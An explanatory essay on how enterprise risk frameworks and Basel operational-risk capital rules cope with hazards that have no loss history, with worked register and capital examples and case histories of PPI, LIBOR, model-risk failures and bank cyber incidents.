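# Enterprise Risk Frameworks and Risks Without a Loss History, Including AI

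## Enterprise risk management and what it assumes about hazards and losses

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide process for identifying, rating, treating and reporting whatever could affect the company's objectives. Banks, insurers, electric utilities and many other firms practise some form of it. It is called "enterprise" risk management because it is meant to handle fraud, fires, lawsuits and failed computer systems in one process, where each department might otherwise manage its own risks.

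Much of this work deals with known hazards and recorded losses. It is less clear what the process can do with a hazard that is new or has never caused a recorded loss. Insurers faced this problem with terrorism after 2001, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence face it now. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how organisations manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It concludes that the safety practices emerging for these systems do not fully match established risk management and may even undermine it.

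### One line of a risk register

The working document of ERM is the risk register, a table with one line for each risk. Suppose a regional bank's register has a line for false invoices.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A fraudster tricks staff into paying a false invoice |
| Cause | Forged emails that seem to come from a regular supplier and give new bank details |
| Likelihood score | 4 out of 5 (several times a year) |
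| Severity score | 2 out of 5 ($10,000 to $100,000 per event) |
| Control | Staff phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before changing any details |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Remaining risk | Likelihood 2, severity 2 |

The bank multiplies the two scores, which gives 8 before the control and 4 after it. It then compares the 4 with the most risk its board will tolerate (its "risk appetite") and either accepts the remaining risk or adds controls. Firms choose their own scales, and many use colours or words instead of numbers.

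The likelihood score of 4 came from the bank's files, where staff had logged eleven such attempts in three years. Suppose the head of payments then adds a risk that has never occurred, a two-week failure of the payment network that every bank in the country shares. Someone guesses a likelihood of 1, meaning less than once in twenty years. Severity is 5, since the bank might not survive. The product is 5, so before controls the outage ranks below the forged invoices. The register presents both likelihood scores in the same way, although only the 4 is based on recorded events.

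Two documents have done much to shape how firms set up this process. The first, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private initiative of five accounting, finance and auditing associations. It sets out twenty principles under five headings: governance and culture, strategy and objective-setting, performance, review and revision, and information and reporting. The register belongs mostly under "performance", where COSO tells an organisation to identify its risks, assess their severity, rank them, choose responses and review them together as a portfolio. Much of the rest concerns the board and the strategy. COSO holds that the most serious losses of value come from a strategy that does not fit the organisation's mission, or from the implications of the strategy it chose, and a register of payment frauds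 would not include either.

The other document is *Risk management* (2018), a short set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that practitioners know as ISO 31000. An organisation first sets the scope and its criteria for how much risk it will take. It identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, and evaluates the results against the criteria. It then treats the risks that need treatment by dropping the activity, removing the source of the risk, changing the likelihood or the consequences, sharing the cost through insurance, or knowingly keeping the risk. Named people are accountable for the risks, and the organisation documents whatever risk remains after treatment and keeps it under review. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whereas safety standards, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, define it by the probability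 and severity of harm to people. Firms cannot be certified as compliant because the document is only guidance. A third edition had reached the committee-draft stage by 2026.

Many firms divide the work of managing risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors restated in July 2026. In the first line, operating managers own the risks and run the controls. In the second, specialist risk and compliance staff advise, monitor and challenge those managers. In the third, internal auditors give the board an independent view of whether the arrangements work.

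### Why similar past events allow prediction

Analysts split losses into frequency, how often loss events occur, and severity, how large each one is. Together these give the distribution of annual losses, which is the range of possible yearly totals and the chance of each. *PRIMER*, Gulija's overview of operational risk in banking (losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events), describes a distribution with a great many small losses and a few extremely large ones, which form the tail. A bank may have records of thousands of mistyped payments but none of a loss large enough to ruin it. Its records then mostly cover small losses, which matter least to its survival. This is a problem for any use of the records, including under the Basel capital rules, which can adjust a bank's required capital for its past losses.

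The method works well where the records are good. For example, an insurer might cover 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year at a cost of $200,000. It can't tell which houses will burn, but it should expect about 10 fires a year, and in roughly three years out of four the number will fall between 7 and 13. With a million houses, it should expect about 1,000 fires, and the typical deviation shrinks from about 32 per cent of the expected number to about 3 per cent. The expected annual cost is $200 per house in both cases. The larger insurer can charge only a little more than that, plus its expenses, and still be fairly sure of staying solvent.

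If an insurer sells n policies whose losses are independent and each have standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely a loss varies), the average loss per policy has standard deviation σ/√n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If instead every pair of losses has correlation ρ, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below ρσ² however many policies the insurer sells. With 10,000 policies, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation of the average about ten times as large as it would be if the losses were independent.

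So the prediction requires many cases that are largely independent and similar enough to count together, and the coming year must resemble the years in the record. Real insurance meets these conditions only roughly. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, observed that fires are not entirely independent, since a fire that has started is likely to spread. He added a commercial requirement that the insurer be able to argue plausibly that each customer pays a fair share of the total, which means sorting customers into classes.

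A record with no events gives little evidence of how likely a hazard is. If a hazard has not occurred in thirty years, and its yearly chance has stayed constant, that history is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of nearly 10 per cent a year, but also with one in a million. The head of payments who scored the network outage 1 could have defended a 2 or a 3 from the same data.

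Knight gave this difference its standard names. He used "risk" for cases in which someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He called it "uncertainty" when nobody can know that, usually because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to a group. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the shape of the die, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few earlier decisions resemble this one. The manufacturer can only make an estimate and then, as Knight noticed, a second estimate of how far to trust the first.

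Both everyday usage and ISO call all of these "risk". Knight did not think the boundary was sharp either. Nothing is absolutely unique, he wrote, and anyone willing to accept a loose enough resemblance can form a class. But the forecast then depends entirely on that resemblance. One person could count the two-week payment outage among "major infrastructure failures" and get a frequency, and another could choose a different class and get a different frequency.

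### The argument under test

A common complaint about ERM is that no one can manage a hazard until it is in the register, because an unlisted hazard has no owner and no control. The complaint also holds that no one can say how likely or costly a hazard is without a loss history, so the scores for hazards that lack one are guesses, as is any ranking that uses them.

Both parts have a strong and a weak version, and critics often switch between them. In the strong version, the frameworks cannot work at all without catalogued hazards and loss data. In the weak version, they still work, but less well, and people's attention shifts towards what the firm has already recorded. A few cases in which a firm used such a framework to manage a hazard with no history would refute the strong version. Testing the weak version requires a comparison, such as whether the bank gave the network outage less thought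 than the forged invoices, relative to what each could cost.

Knight described a practice that counts against the strong version, at least for insurance. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, or guarantee the weather in a place that had no weather records. Knight called this "almost pure guesswork", but reported that the premiums covered the losses when the estimates were conservative and competent. He explained that errors of judgement on many unrelated ventures tend to cancel out, so the underwriter is still pooling, but with judgements instead of similar events.

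Errors in judgment can cancel out over a long series of decisions. This helps an underwriter who writes many unusual policies, none of them large enough to ruin the business. Knight thought a sensible person would hardly ever treat a decision as an isolated case, except when it puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. In that case, one bad guess can end the series before other decisions offset it.

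### Power's critique and the obvious reply

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has argued forcefully for the weak version. *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) blames ERM for part of the "intellectual failure" behind the financial crisis. It argues that the security ERM provides is at best limited to certain states of the world and at worst an illusion.

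Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a detailed review of the essay, compares the criticized design to a thermostat. The firm sets a limit, monitors the risks it has identified, and corrects whatever crosses the limit. When something goes badly wrong, managers tend to blame poor execution or office politics and leave the design unchanged.

Power argues that paperwork draws attention away from imagining what else could go wrong. In this view, ERM is essentially an accountant's blueprint, so people who implement it tend to multiply detailed controls, each with its own documents. Producing this evidence takes up the working day and leaves little time to think about other possible failures. The work is heavy, but it comforts people in a way that imagining failures does not, because it deals with familiar internal routines and assures them that they are following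 accepted principles. Power calls the auditable paperwork "a defence against anxiety".

Power also argues that a single risk appetite for a whole organisation is a fiction, because different groups within it tolerate different things, and that a firm would do better to discuss the disagreement openly. He adds that ERM embeds controls within each entity and so misses the connections between entities. In the payment network, for example, every bank in the country could list the outage in an excellent register, but none of those registers would show what happens when all the banks stop paying one another on the same morning.

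Power's critique supports the part of the argument about drifting attention more than the part about loss data. Power objects that firms attend to what an auditor can check, which may differ from what has caused losses. Firms could neglect a hazard with a long and costly history if its controls left no documents, and they could spend months on a hazard with no history if it generated enough forms. Power also argues largely from how the frameworks are built. Figures on how risk managers spend their hours would be better evidence.

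As remedies, he recommends scenario analysis, in which people from different departments trace together how an event would unfold, and looks to business continuity management, the practice of keeping an organisation running through a disaster. A firm can prepare to some extent for a hazard it never listed by preparing for the effects. For example, a bank that can move its operations to a second building can do so after a fire, a flood, or an event it had not foreseen.

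Defenders of ERM can point to the text of the frameworks. ISO 31000 does not require organisations to hold loss data. It allows people to determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively". It lists future expectations beside historical information among the inputs, and tells organisations to consider indicators of emerging risks and the limits of their own knowledge. It also acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, and recommends a combination of techniques for them. COSO's framework has a principle on substantial change. In 2017 COSO also responded to what it called misconceptions about its 2004 framework, insisting that ERM is "more than a risk listing" and "not a checklist", presumably because some users had treated it that way.

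This shows that the strong claim about measurement is wrong as a reading of the texts. The claim about the list holds up better, because analysis, evaluation and treatment in ISO's process all start from a risk that somebody has identified. ISO urges people to look widely, but a hazard they miss goes untreated unless a general precaution happens to cover it. The weak claim about measurement is harder to settle from the documents, because it concerns how people use the freedom they have. Power's later essay *Artefacts of risk management*, abridged from a 2016 volume of studies of risk managers at work, describes practitioners "sometimes resisting and sometimes succumbing" to the logic of auditability. ISO permits the head of payments to score the network outage by judgement, but it does not oblige the board to spend anything on the strength of that score.

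## How banks turn recorded losses into capital

ISO 31000 lets a firm assess a risk without loss data. Bank regulators require banks to collect such data, and under some versions of their rules, a bank's record of losses affects how much capital it must hold. Capital is money from shareholders and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. The bank rules should therefore be the framework least able to work without a loss history.

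The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. National regulators adopt its standards, usually with changes. For operational risk, the Committee first let large banks build statistical models of their own losses. It later replaced the models with a formula that depends mostly on a bank's size.

### Modelling the worst year in a thousand

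Basel II, the Committee's 2004 accord, called the modelling option the advanced measurement approach. A bank sorted its losses into a 56-cell grid of eight business lines by seven types of event. For each cell, it typically fitted one distribution to the frequency of losses and another to their severity.

The bank then simulated many possible years. Suppose it has 25 sizeable losses in an average year and, for simplicity, puts them all in one cell. For each simulated year, a computer draws a number of losses, perhaps 22, then draws 22 sizes from the severity distribution and adds them up. After a million simulated years, the bank sorts the totals and finds the one that only 1,000 exceed. This is the 99.9th percentile, and the bank holds that much capital. With more than one cell, it also has to assume how often bad years in different cells coincide.

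If the model is right, the capital covers a year's losses in all but one year in a thousand. No bank has a thousand years of records, so it matters how much of the capital figure comes from the data and how much from the curves fitted to them.

Operational losses have such a heavy tail that a single loss usually makes up most of the total in the very worst years. The 99.9th percentile of the annual total is therefore close to the size x that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded by some loss during the year. With 25 losses a year, this means:

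25 × P(loss > x) = 1/1,000, so P(loss > x) = 1/25,000

To estimate x from the data without assuming a shape for the tail, a bank needs about 1,000 times its yearly number of losses. This bank has 25 losses a year, so it needs about 25,000, and ten years of records give it 250. If the losses are spread evenly over the 56 cells, each cell gets one about every two years.

So the bank has to extrapolate. Suppose it records losses above €20,000, and the chance that a recorded loss exceeds x is (20,000/x)^α, a common model of heavy tails. If the bank estimates from 250 losses that α is 1.2, the 1-in-25,000 loss is about €92m. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for α runs from about 1.05 to 1.35. The 1-in-25,000 loss is about €309m if α is 1.05 and about €36m if it is 1.35.

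This range assumes that the bank has chosen the right kind of curve. The bank could instead fit a lognormal distribution to the amount by which each loss exceeds €20,000. A lognormal curve can match the first curve at the median and the 99th percentile but still put the 1-in-25,000 loss at about €15m instead of €92m. The bank can hardly tell from its records which curve is better, because only two or three of the 250 losses lie beyond the 99th percentile.

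The bank also cannot wait to see whether its model works, because ten years without annual losses above its capital would be only weak evidence for the model. The chance of ten such years is 99 per cent if the model is right. It is still 90 per cent if the true chance of losses exceeding capital in a given year is 1 in 100, ten times what the model implies.

Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, examined whether banks could meet the 99.9 per cent standard with the data then available, including data from outside the bank, and how hard it was to fit the distributions and validate the models. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the regulations to avoid them.

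### Borrowed losses and imagined ones

Banks filled the gap partly with data on other banks' losses. The Operational Riskdata Exchange Association (ORX) began as a way to collect data for these models, according to Risk.net's *Does Basel’s op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* (2024). In theory, pooling fills the gap quickly, since a hundred banks each recording 25 losses a year would produce 25,000 records in ten years.

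But the pooled records have to describe the same kind of risk. A global investment bank's trading scandal may have little bearing on a savings bank with no trading floor, so the modeller faces Knight's problem of deciding which past cases are similar enough to count. Quality was also a problem. According to The Global Treasurer's *Operational Risk* (2005), the industry had no consistent method of collecting operational loss data in the early days.

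The records are also not independent of one another. According to the Risk.net article, many of the losses that banks recorded in 2012 were fines and settlements over alleged failings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Records from a hundred banks over the same ten years still cover only one decade of financial history.

One approach was to treat ordinary and extreme losses separately. *Practical Methods for Measuring and Managing Operational Risk*, a case study of a large financial institution, covers four cells of the grid (two business lines by two event types). For each cell, it fits one curve to "normal" losses and another to "extreme" ones, and it proposes a way to add external data. Using separate curves keeps thousands of small losses from determining the shape of the tail, but there are still few extreme losses for fitting the second curve.

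The other substitute was scenario analysis. Mignola and Ugoccioni, in *Sources of uncertainty in modeling operational risk losses*, describe historical or scenario losses as the basic component of most of the industry's models. A bank might ask a panel of managers how often a rogue trader could cost it €1bn and enter the answer in its model alongside the recorded losses.

The panel's answer can matter more than the bank's entire loss record. For the bank whose 99.9th percentile was €92m, the percentile rises to about €165m if the panel says a €1bn loss would happen once in 2,000 years. It rises to about €1bn if the panel says once in 500 years, because a loss of that size is then more likely than the 1-in-1,000 standard. Managers cannot tell from experience which of the two frequencies is right.

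Still, scenarios let banks hold capital against events that had never happened, even though the framework was built around loss data. The head of payments who worried about a two-week network outage could have written a scenario for it, and the bank's capital could have risen before any outage occurred. The scenario used judgement in place of the missing data, and the resulting figure looked just as precise as one based on real losses.

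### The formula that replaced the models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision dropped the models from its standards in reforms it completed in December 2017. One of its complaints at the time was a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risks, and this criticism covered much more than operational risk. The Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach* sets out the current rules, which took effect internationally in January 2023. They prescribe the same formula for every bank, although some countries have yet to adopt it.

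The capital calculation starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size that adds up three-year averages of three kinds of items from its financial statements: interest, leases and dividends; services; and financial items such as trading results. The bank multiplies the first €1bn of the indicator by 12 per cent, the next €29bn by 15 per cent and anything above €30bn by 18 per cent. The sum is the business indicator component (BIC). For a bank with an indicator of €35bn, the BIC is €0.12bn + €4.35bn + €0.90bn = €5.37bn.

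The bank then adjusts this figure for its past losses with the internal loss multiplier (ILM):

Capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

LC = 15 × average annual losses over the last ten years

Here LC is the loss component, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1 and past losses don't change the capital requirement. A bank holds more capital if its losses are heavier for its size, and less if they are lighter. The power of 0.8 and the logarithm both weaken the effect of very large losses.

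Because the record can now change capital directly, the Committee has detailed rules about what goes into it. A bank counts every event that cost it at least €20,000 over the ten-year window, so an event that cost €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next counts as a €23,000 loss. National regulators may raise the threshold to €100,000 for banks with an indicator above €1bn. The bank subtracts any money it has recovered, including insurance payouts once they arrive. It includes legal fees and repairs that follow directly from the event, but leaves out insurance premiums and later spending on better controls. If one data breach leads to fraud against many customers, the losses count as one event.

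Banks assign each loss to the year in which it enters their accounts. A loss from a lawsuit enters the accounts when the bank sets aside a reserve for the probable cost, which may be years after the conduct that led to the lawsuit. The loss database can therefore lag well behind events inside the bank.

The calculation leaves out events that cost nothing, so it would exclude both the forged invoices that the regional bank's staff caught and the network outage that has not happened. Even the losses that a bank this small does record might not affect its capital requirement. If its business indicator is €1bn or less, the multiplier is 1 unless its supervisor allows it to include losses.

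The formula uses only total losses, not the seven event types. A supervisor may ask a bank to assign its losses to those types, but a new kind of loss that fits none of them well raises capital by as much as a familiar loss of the same size.

### What a new hazard does to the result

Consider again the bank with a BIC of €5.37bn. The table shows the capital that it would need with four different ten-year records.

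| Ten-year record | Average annual losses | LC | ILM | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | €0 | €0 | 0.54 | €2.91bn |
| Losses typical for its size | €358m | €5.37bn | 1 | €5.37bn |
| The same, plus one loss of €2bn | €558m | €8.37bn | 1.146 | €6.15bn |
| Losses that double its capital | €3.13bn | €47bn | 2 | €10.74bn |

Suppose the bank has typical losses and takes on a new hazard that could cost it €2bn. Its capital requirement doesn't change at first. If the loss occurs, average losses rise by €200m a year, the multiplier rises to about 1.146, and the bank needs about €0.78bn more capital just after losing €2bn. Ten years later, the loss drops out of the average and the extra requirement disappears, even if the hazard is no smaller.

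The same delay applies if the bank fixes the problem. A better control might start preventing repeats within months, but the old loss can stay in the calculation for ten years. Supervisors may let a bank exclude a loss that is no longer relevant, but the Committee wants this to be rare and suggests keeping the loss in the database for at least three years first.

The bank with no recorded losses still holds €2.91bn in capital, which can be used for losses from any hazard, including a fraud, a flood or something nobody had thought of. The strong version of the complaint is therefore wrong here too, because a rule that sets capital by size gives a bank some protection against hazards missing from every list and database.

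A bank with a clean loss record gets a discount of almost half, whether it is well run or a rare and very costly event just hasn't happened yet. The Committee treats missing records differently from clean ones. A bank with less than five years of good data holds the full BIC, with no discount, and a bank whose records fail the quality standards holds at least that much. But this safeguard applies to the database as a whole. Within a good database, a dangerous hazard that has never caused a loss adds nothing to the bank's recorded losses, just like a harmless one.

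### Do past losses predict later ones?

The multiplier makes sense only if banks with heavy past losses tend to have heavy future losses. US regulators cited this link when they proposed a multiplier in July 2023. Travis Hill, then vice-chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), doubted it at the time. He suspected that the regulators were overstating how well anyone can predict operational risk, and he wondered whether the multiplier was least likely to capture the risks that matter most for capital.

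To test Hill's suspicion, the Risk.net article used data from ORX's news service to compare the 20 banks with the largest operational losses in 2012 with the 20 for 2022. Seven banks were on both lists, and an eighth, Santander, was on the 2022 list and just missed the 2012 one. All eight were among the banks that regulators class as globally systemic. Big banks have big losses, so size may explain the overlap. Otherwise, with thousands of banks in the world, so much overlap would suggest that large losses persist at particular banks. If the multiplier mostly reflects size, it repeats what the business indicator already measures.

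The comparison is suggestive but rough, because it uses two single years a decade apart, whereas the multiplier uses a ten-year average, and it does not adjust for size. A small bank could have unusually heavy losses for its size in both years and still appear on neither list.

The article's better evidence concerns banks that failed. Four banks on the 2012 list, including Stanford International, had suffered enormous frauds by their own senior executives. None survived, so an extra charge in later years would not have helped them. Credit Suisse was only on the 2022 list, shortly before it nearly failed. Operational risk managers at a conference in June 2024 were worried because they expected cyber attacks, the use of AI and climate change to dominate future losses, and past losses had little connection with any of these.

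In *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk*, however, Federal Reserve economists Curti and Migueis (2023) found that past operational losses help to predict future ones even after controlling for a wide range of banks' financial characteristics. This finding is directly relevant to the objection about size. In the version in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, they report that the result holds for all types of operational loss event, so a few predictable categories, such as card fraud, cannot fully explain it.

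They suggest that past losses reflect qualities that are hard to measure directly, such as a bank's controls, culture and appetite for risk. If they are right, a loss history could have some value even for a new hazard. A bank that often pays the wrong people may also be slow to patch its software, and so more exposed to a kind of cyber attack it has never suffered. A loss history would not help with the network outage, which would hit banks at the same time regardless of how careful they were.

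*Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (Curti and Migueis, 2016), an earlier paper, is more relevant to extreme losses. It used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen point in the range of outcomes, such as the loss a bank would exceed in only one year out of twenty. Ordinary regression estimates the average. The paper found that past losses predicted exposure to extreme losses, and that measures of how often losses occurred were particularly good predictors. Small losses may therefore be more informative about a bank's survival than their size suggests.

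The formula uses only amounts of money, so one loss of €2bn has the same effect on the multiplier as 100,000 losses of €20,000. A formula built on the 2016 result would instead give more weight to the 100,000 losses, since frequent failures suggest weak controls.

The critics and the economists disagree less than it seems. Past losses can help a regulator tell which of two similar banks is more likely to have serious trouble, which is much easier than estimating the worst loss in a thousand years. A single fraud can still ruin a bank that ranks well. The evidence from Curti and Migueis is a good reason to keep looking at loss records, but it does not show that 15 times the ten-year average, raised to the power of 0.8, is the right way to use them.

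### Where regulators have dropped the multiplier

The Basel standard lets national regulators set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that capital depends on the business indicator alone. The European Union has done this, and the UK will do so from 1 January 2027.

In a near-final policy statement of 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, accepted that past losses can provide important information but thought it inappropriate to link capital to them mechanically. It considered past events generally poor predictors because operational losses are infrequent and can be very large. It also cited evidence that size is the main difference between banks' operational risks, and that losses grow more than proportionally with the business indicator.

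Of 25 respondents who commented on the operational risk proposals, 20 supported setting the multiplier to 1. One objected that this was blunt and unfair to firms with low losses. That respondent had a point, because a bank with no recorded losses misses out on a discount of up to 46 per cent of its BIC.

The Prudential Regulation Authority confirmed the policy without substantive change in *PS1/26* (2026), published in January. ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* (2026) estimates from 2025 data that, even without the multiplier, UK banks' operational risk requirement will be about 26 per cent higher than under the current approaches.

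In the United States, the largest banks still calculate operational risk with their own models. On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed replacing those models with a version of the standardised approach that has no multiplier, according to *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The FDIC, by then chaired by Hill, approved the proposal unanimously, and the Federal Reserve's board approved it by six votes to one.

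The change would nearly halve the calculated operational risk of the nine bank holding companies that would have to use the new approach, according to the agencies' estimates, reproduced by the law firm Debevoise (2026). Their risk-weighted assets for operational risk, which are 12.5 times the basic capital requirement, would fall from $1,745bn under the models to $927bn. The basic capital requirement would therefore fall from about $140bn to $74bn.

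Nevertheless, the agencies expect the operational risk part of the requirement these banks actually face to rise by 14.9 per cent once other proposed changes are included. The banks currently calculate their capital ratios in two ways and must meet the stricter result. Only one calculation uses their operational risk models, and across the group the other is now stricter.

The US rule was not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote on it by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

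### What loss records still do

Even without a multiplier, the US proposal would still count past losses, because it would include total operational losses in one part of the business indicator, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The effect would be much smaller than under the multiplier. If a $2bn loss entered in full, the three-year average would rise by about $0.67bn. At Basel's top rate of 18 per cent, the bank would need about $0.12bn more capital for three years, or 6 per cent of the loss. In the earlier example, a €2bn loss raised the requirement under the Basel formula by about €0.78bn for ten years, or 39 per cent of the loss.

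Banks must also keep recording their losses. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's standard, banks with an indicator above €1bn must publish their annual losses for the last ten years, even where the multiplier is 1. UK Finance (2023), the British banking industry's trade body, questioned why its members should keep collecting ten years of losses that would no longer affect this part of their capital, and asked the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to drop the reporting and disclosure requirements. The PRA instead kept its data rules in line with the Basel standard.

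UK supervisors also use loss data when they decide whether a particular bank needs more capital than the standard minimum. They judge how relevant the bank's past losses are to its future ones, so they can discount an old loss from a business that the bank has closed, or give weight to a run of small failures. The formula for the minimum can do neither unless the bank wins a formal exclusion. Relying on judgement makes the requirements less consistent, since two supervisors might read the same record differently.

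Loss records are also useful in stress tests, where regulators estimate how much banks would lose in a severe recession. Curti, Migueis and a third Federal Reserve economist, Robert Stewart, suggested that a bank's size and past losses together give the most accurate projection of its operational losses under stress, as Risk.net reported in *Fed economists float new way to project op risk losses*.

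Past losses also influence the rates in the standard formula, which apply to every bank. For example, the US proposal would reduce the investment management income and expenses counted in the indicator by 70 per cent, because this business has had lower operational risk in the past. A bank can benefit from the industry's good record even when its own record no longer affects its capital requirement. If investment managers adopted a new technology that could fail at all of them at once, the discount would stay the same until regulators changed the rule.

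## How cyber, conduct and model risk became bank risk categories

When a bank records a loss, it must also classify it by type. The type can determine who in the bank hears about the loss and who has to prevent the next one, though it plays no part in the Basel capital formula. The Basel Committee introduced seven event types with Basel II in 2004, and its current standard has the same seven. Cyber, conduct and model risk are not among them, although large banks now manage all three as major risks.

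### Where the seven event types put later concerns

| Event type | Examples on the Committee's list |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Unreported trades, embezzlement, bribes |
| External fraud | Robbery, forgery, hacking damage, theft of information |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination, injury claims, strikes |
| Clients, products and business practices | Aggressive sales, market manipulation, model errors |
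| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Hardware, software and power failures |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Data entry errors, missed deadlines, disputes with suppliers |

Each type has sub-categories, which cover most of the later concerns about cyber, conduct and model risk. Hacking comes under "systems security", a part of external fraud. Model errors are a kind of "product flaw". Mis-selling, which means selling customers unsuitable products or misleading them about the terms, comes under suitability and disclosure failures, a part of clients, products and business practices.

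The list sorts losses by what happened, so losses with a common cause can end up in different categories. If a hacker steals money, the bank files the loss under external fraud. If an attack shuts down the bank's servers, it may file the loss under business disruption, and a failure at a software supplier could go under execution. The bank could lose a lot to computer attacks without any line in its records showing the total.

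Some losses fit two types. Internal fraud includes acts intended to get around regulations, which would cover a trader who deliberately rigs a market. But the Committee lists market manipulation under clients, products and business practices, a type it defines as losses from unintentional or negligent failures or from flaws in products.

Banks use event types to classify losses after they happen. A risk category used in day-to-day management has a responsible executive, limits on how much of the risk the bank will accept, and controls. Suppose a bank pays branch staff a commission for selling insurance with loans. Nobody complains in the first year, so the bank records no losses from mis-selling. An executive responsible for sales conduct could still examine the commission, check a sample of sales, and find self-employed customers paying for redundancy cover they could never use. Without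 that executive, the bank might not learn of the problem until it has to compensate those customers.

### Conduct risk: the warnings came before the losses

UK banks sold payment protection insurance (PPI) in roughly this way for years. PPI was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. In September 2005 the consumer charity Citizens Advice complained formally to the Office of Fair Trading that the policies were expensive, badly sold and often useless. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, fined several sellers over the next few years, but the amounts were small. The largest was a £7m fine for the bank Alliance & Leicester in 2008.

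The banks' trade association challenged the FSA's rules on handling past complaints in court and lost in April 2011. Lloyds set aside £3.2bn within weeks. Firms had paid customers more than £38bn by the time the claims process wound down after a deadline in August 2019.

The second scandal concerned LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' own reports of what it would cost them to borrow from one another. The *Wall Street Journal* questioned those reports in spring 2008. In June 2012 US and UK authorities fined Barclays about £290m for false submissions, and six months later UBS agreed to pay about $1.5bn. By 2015 penalties across the industry totalled roughly $9bn.

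Outsiders had therefore described both problems years before the banks paid much for them. PPI customers had been losing money all along, but a bank did not record those losses in its loss database until it had to repay the customers. The FSA was using the term "conduct risk" by early 2011, when it published a *Retail Conduct Risk Outlook*. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU bank supervisors, defined the term in its guidelines in December 2014, nine years after the Citizens Advice complaint.

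A longer list of hazards would not have helped much here. In 2004, before most of these losses, Basel's list already included aggressive sales, failures to inform retail customers and market manipulation. PPI was also very profitable, which gave banks a reason not to look closely at it. A firm can fail to act on a listed hazard because the activity behind it makes money, a different problem from the unlisted hazards that critics of ERM commonly complain about.

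### Model risk: guidance before the crisis, and more after it

Model risk is the risk of losing money from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. US regulators worried about it long before it had much of a loss history. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which relied heavily on models, lost about $4.6bn and its creditors had to rescue it. The OCC issued guidance on validating models in general in 2000.

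The largest losses came later. UBS wrote down $18.7bn on US mortgage positions in 2007. In a report to shareholders the next year, it acknowledged that its risk models had used five years of data from a mostly favourable period. Although the models had plenty of data, none of it came from a period like the one that followed.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It called for banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor their performance. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough standing to get a model changed. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the financial crisis, when banks'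 models underestimated how far losses would move together under stress. The crisis explains the scale of the guidance better than its origin, since the OCC had already been working on model risk for 14 years.

Model failures continued after model risk became its own category. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2bn on credit derivatives traded in London, in what became known as the London Whale affair. The bank had introduced a new model that roughly halved the portfolio's measured risk. Its 2013 review found that staff copied data by hand into the model's spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued.

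### Cyber risk: small losses and narrow escapes

In 1994 a group led by a Russian programmer, Vladimir Levin, moved about $10m out of Citibank customers' accounts by computer. The bank recovered all but about $400,000. Ten years later Basel's list included losses like this, but the sums were still small compared with those for mis-selling.

Later incidents were often alarming but cost banks little. In 2014 hackers stole contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses from JPMorgan, which reported no unusual fraud against those customers. In February 2016 thieves sent false payment instructions in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, trying to move $951m from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and stole $81m. A loss database would show the $81m, but a supervisor estimating what such an attack could cost would give more weight to the $951m.

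New York State proposed cyber rules for financial firms that September, and they took effect in March 2017. They required each firm to name a chief information security officer, so cyber risk had a legally required owner. Federal rules also give US banks 36 hours to notify their regulators of serious breaches (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

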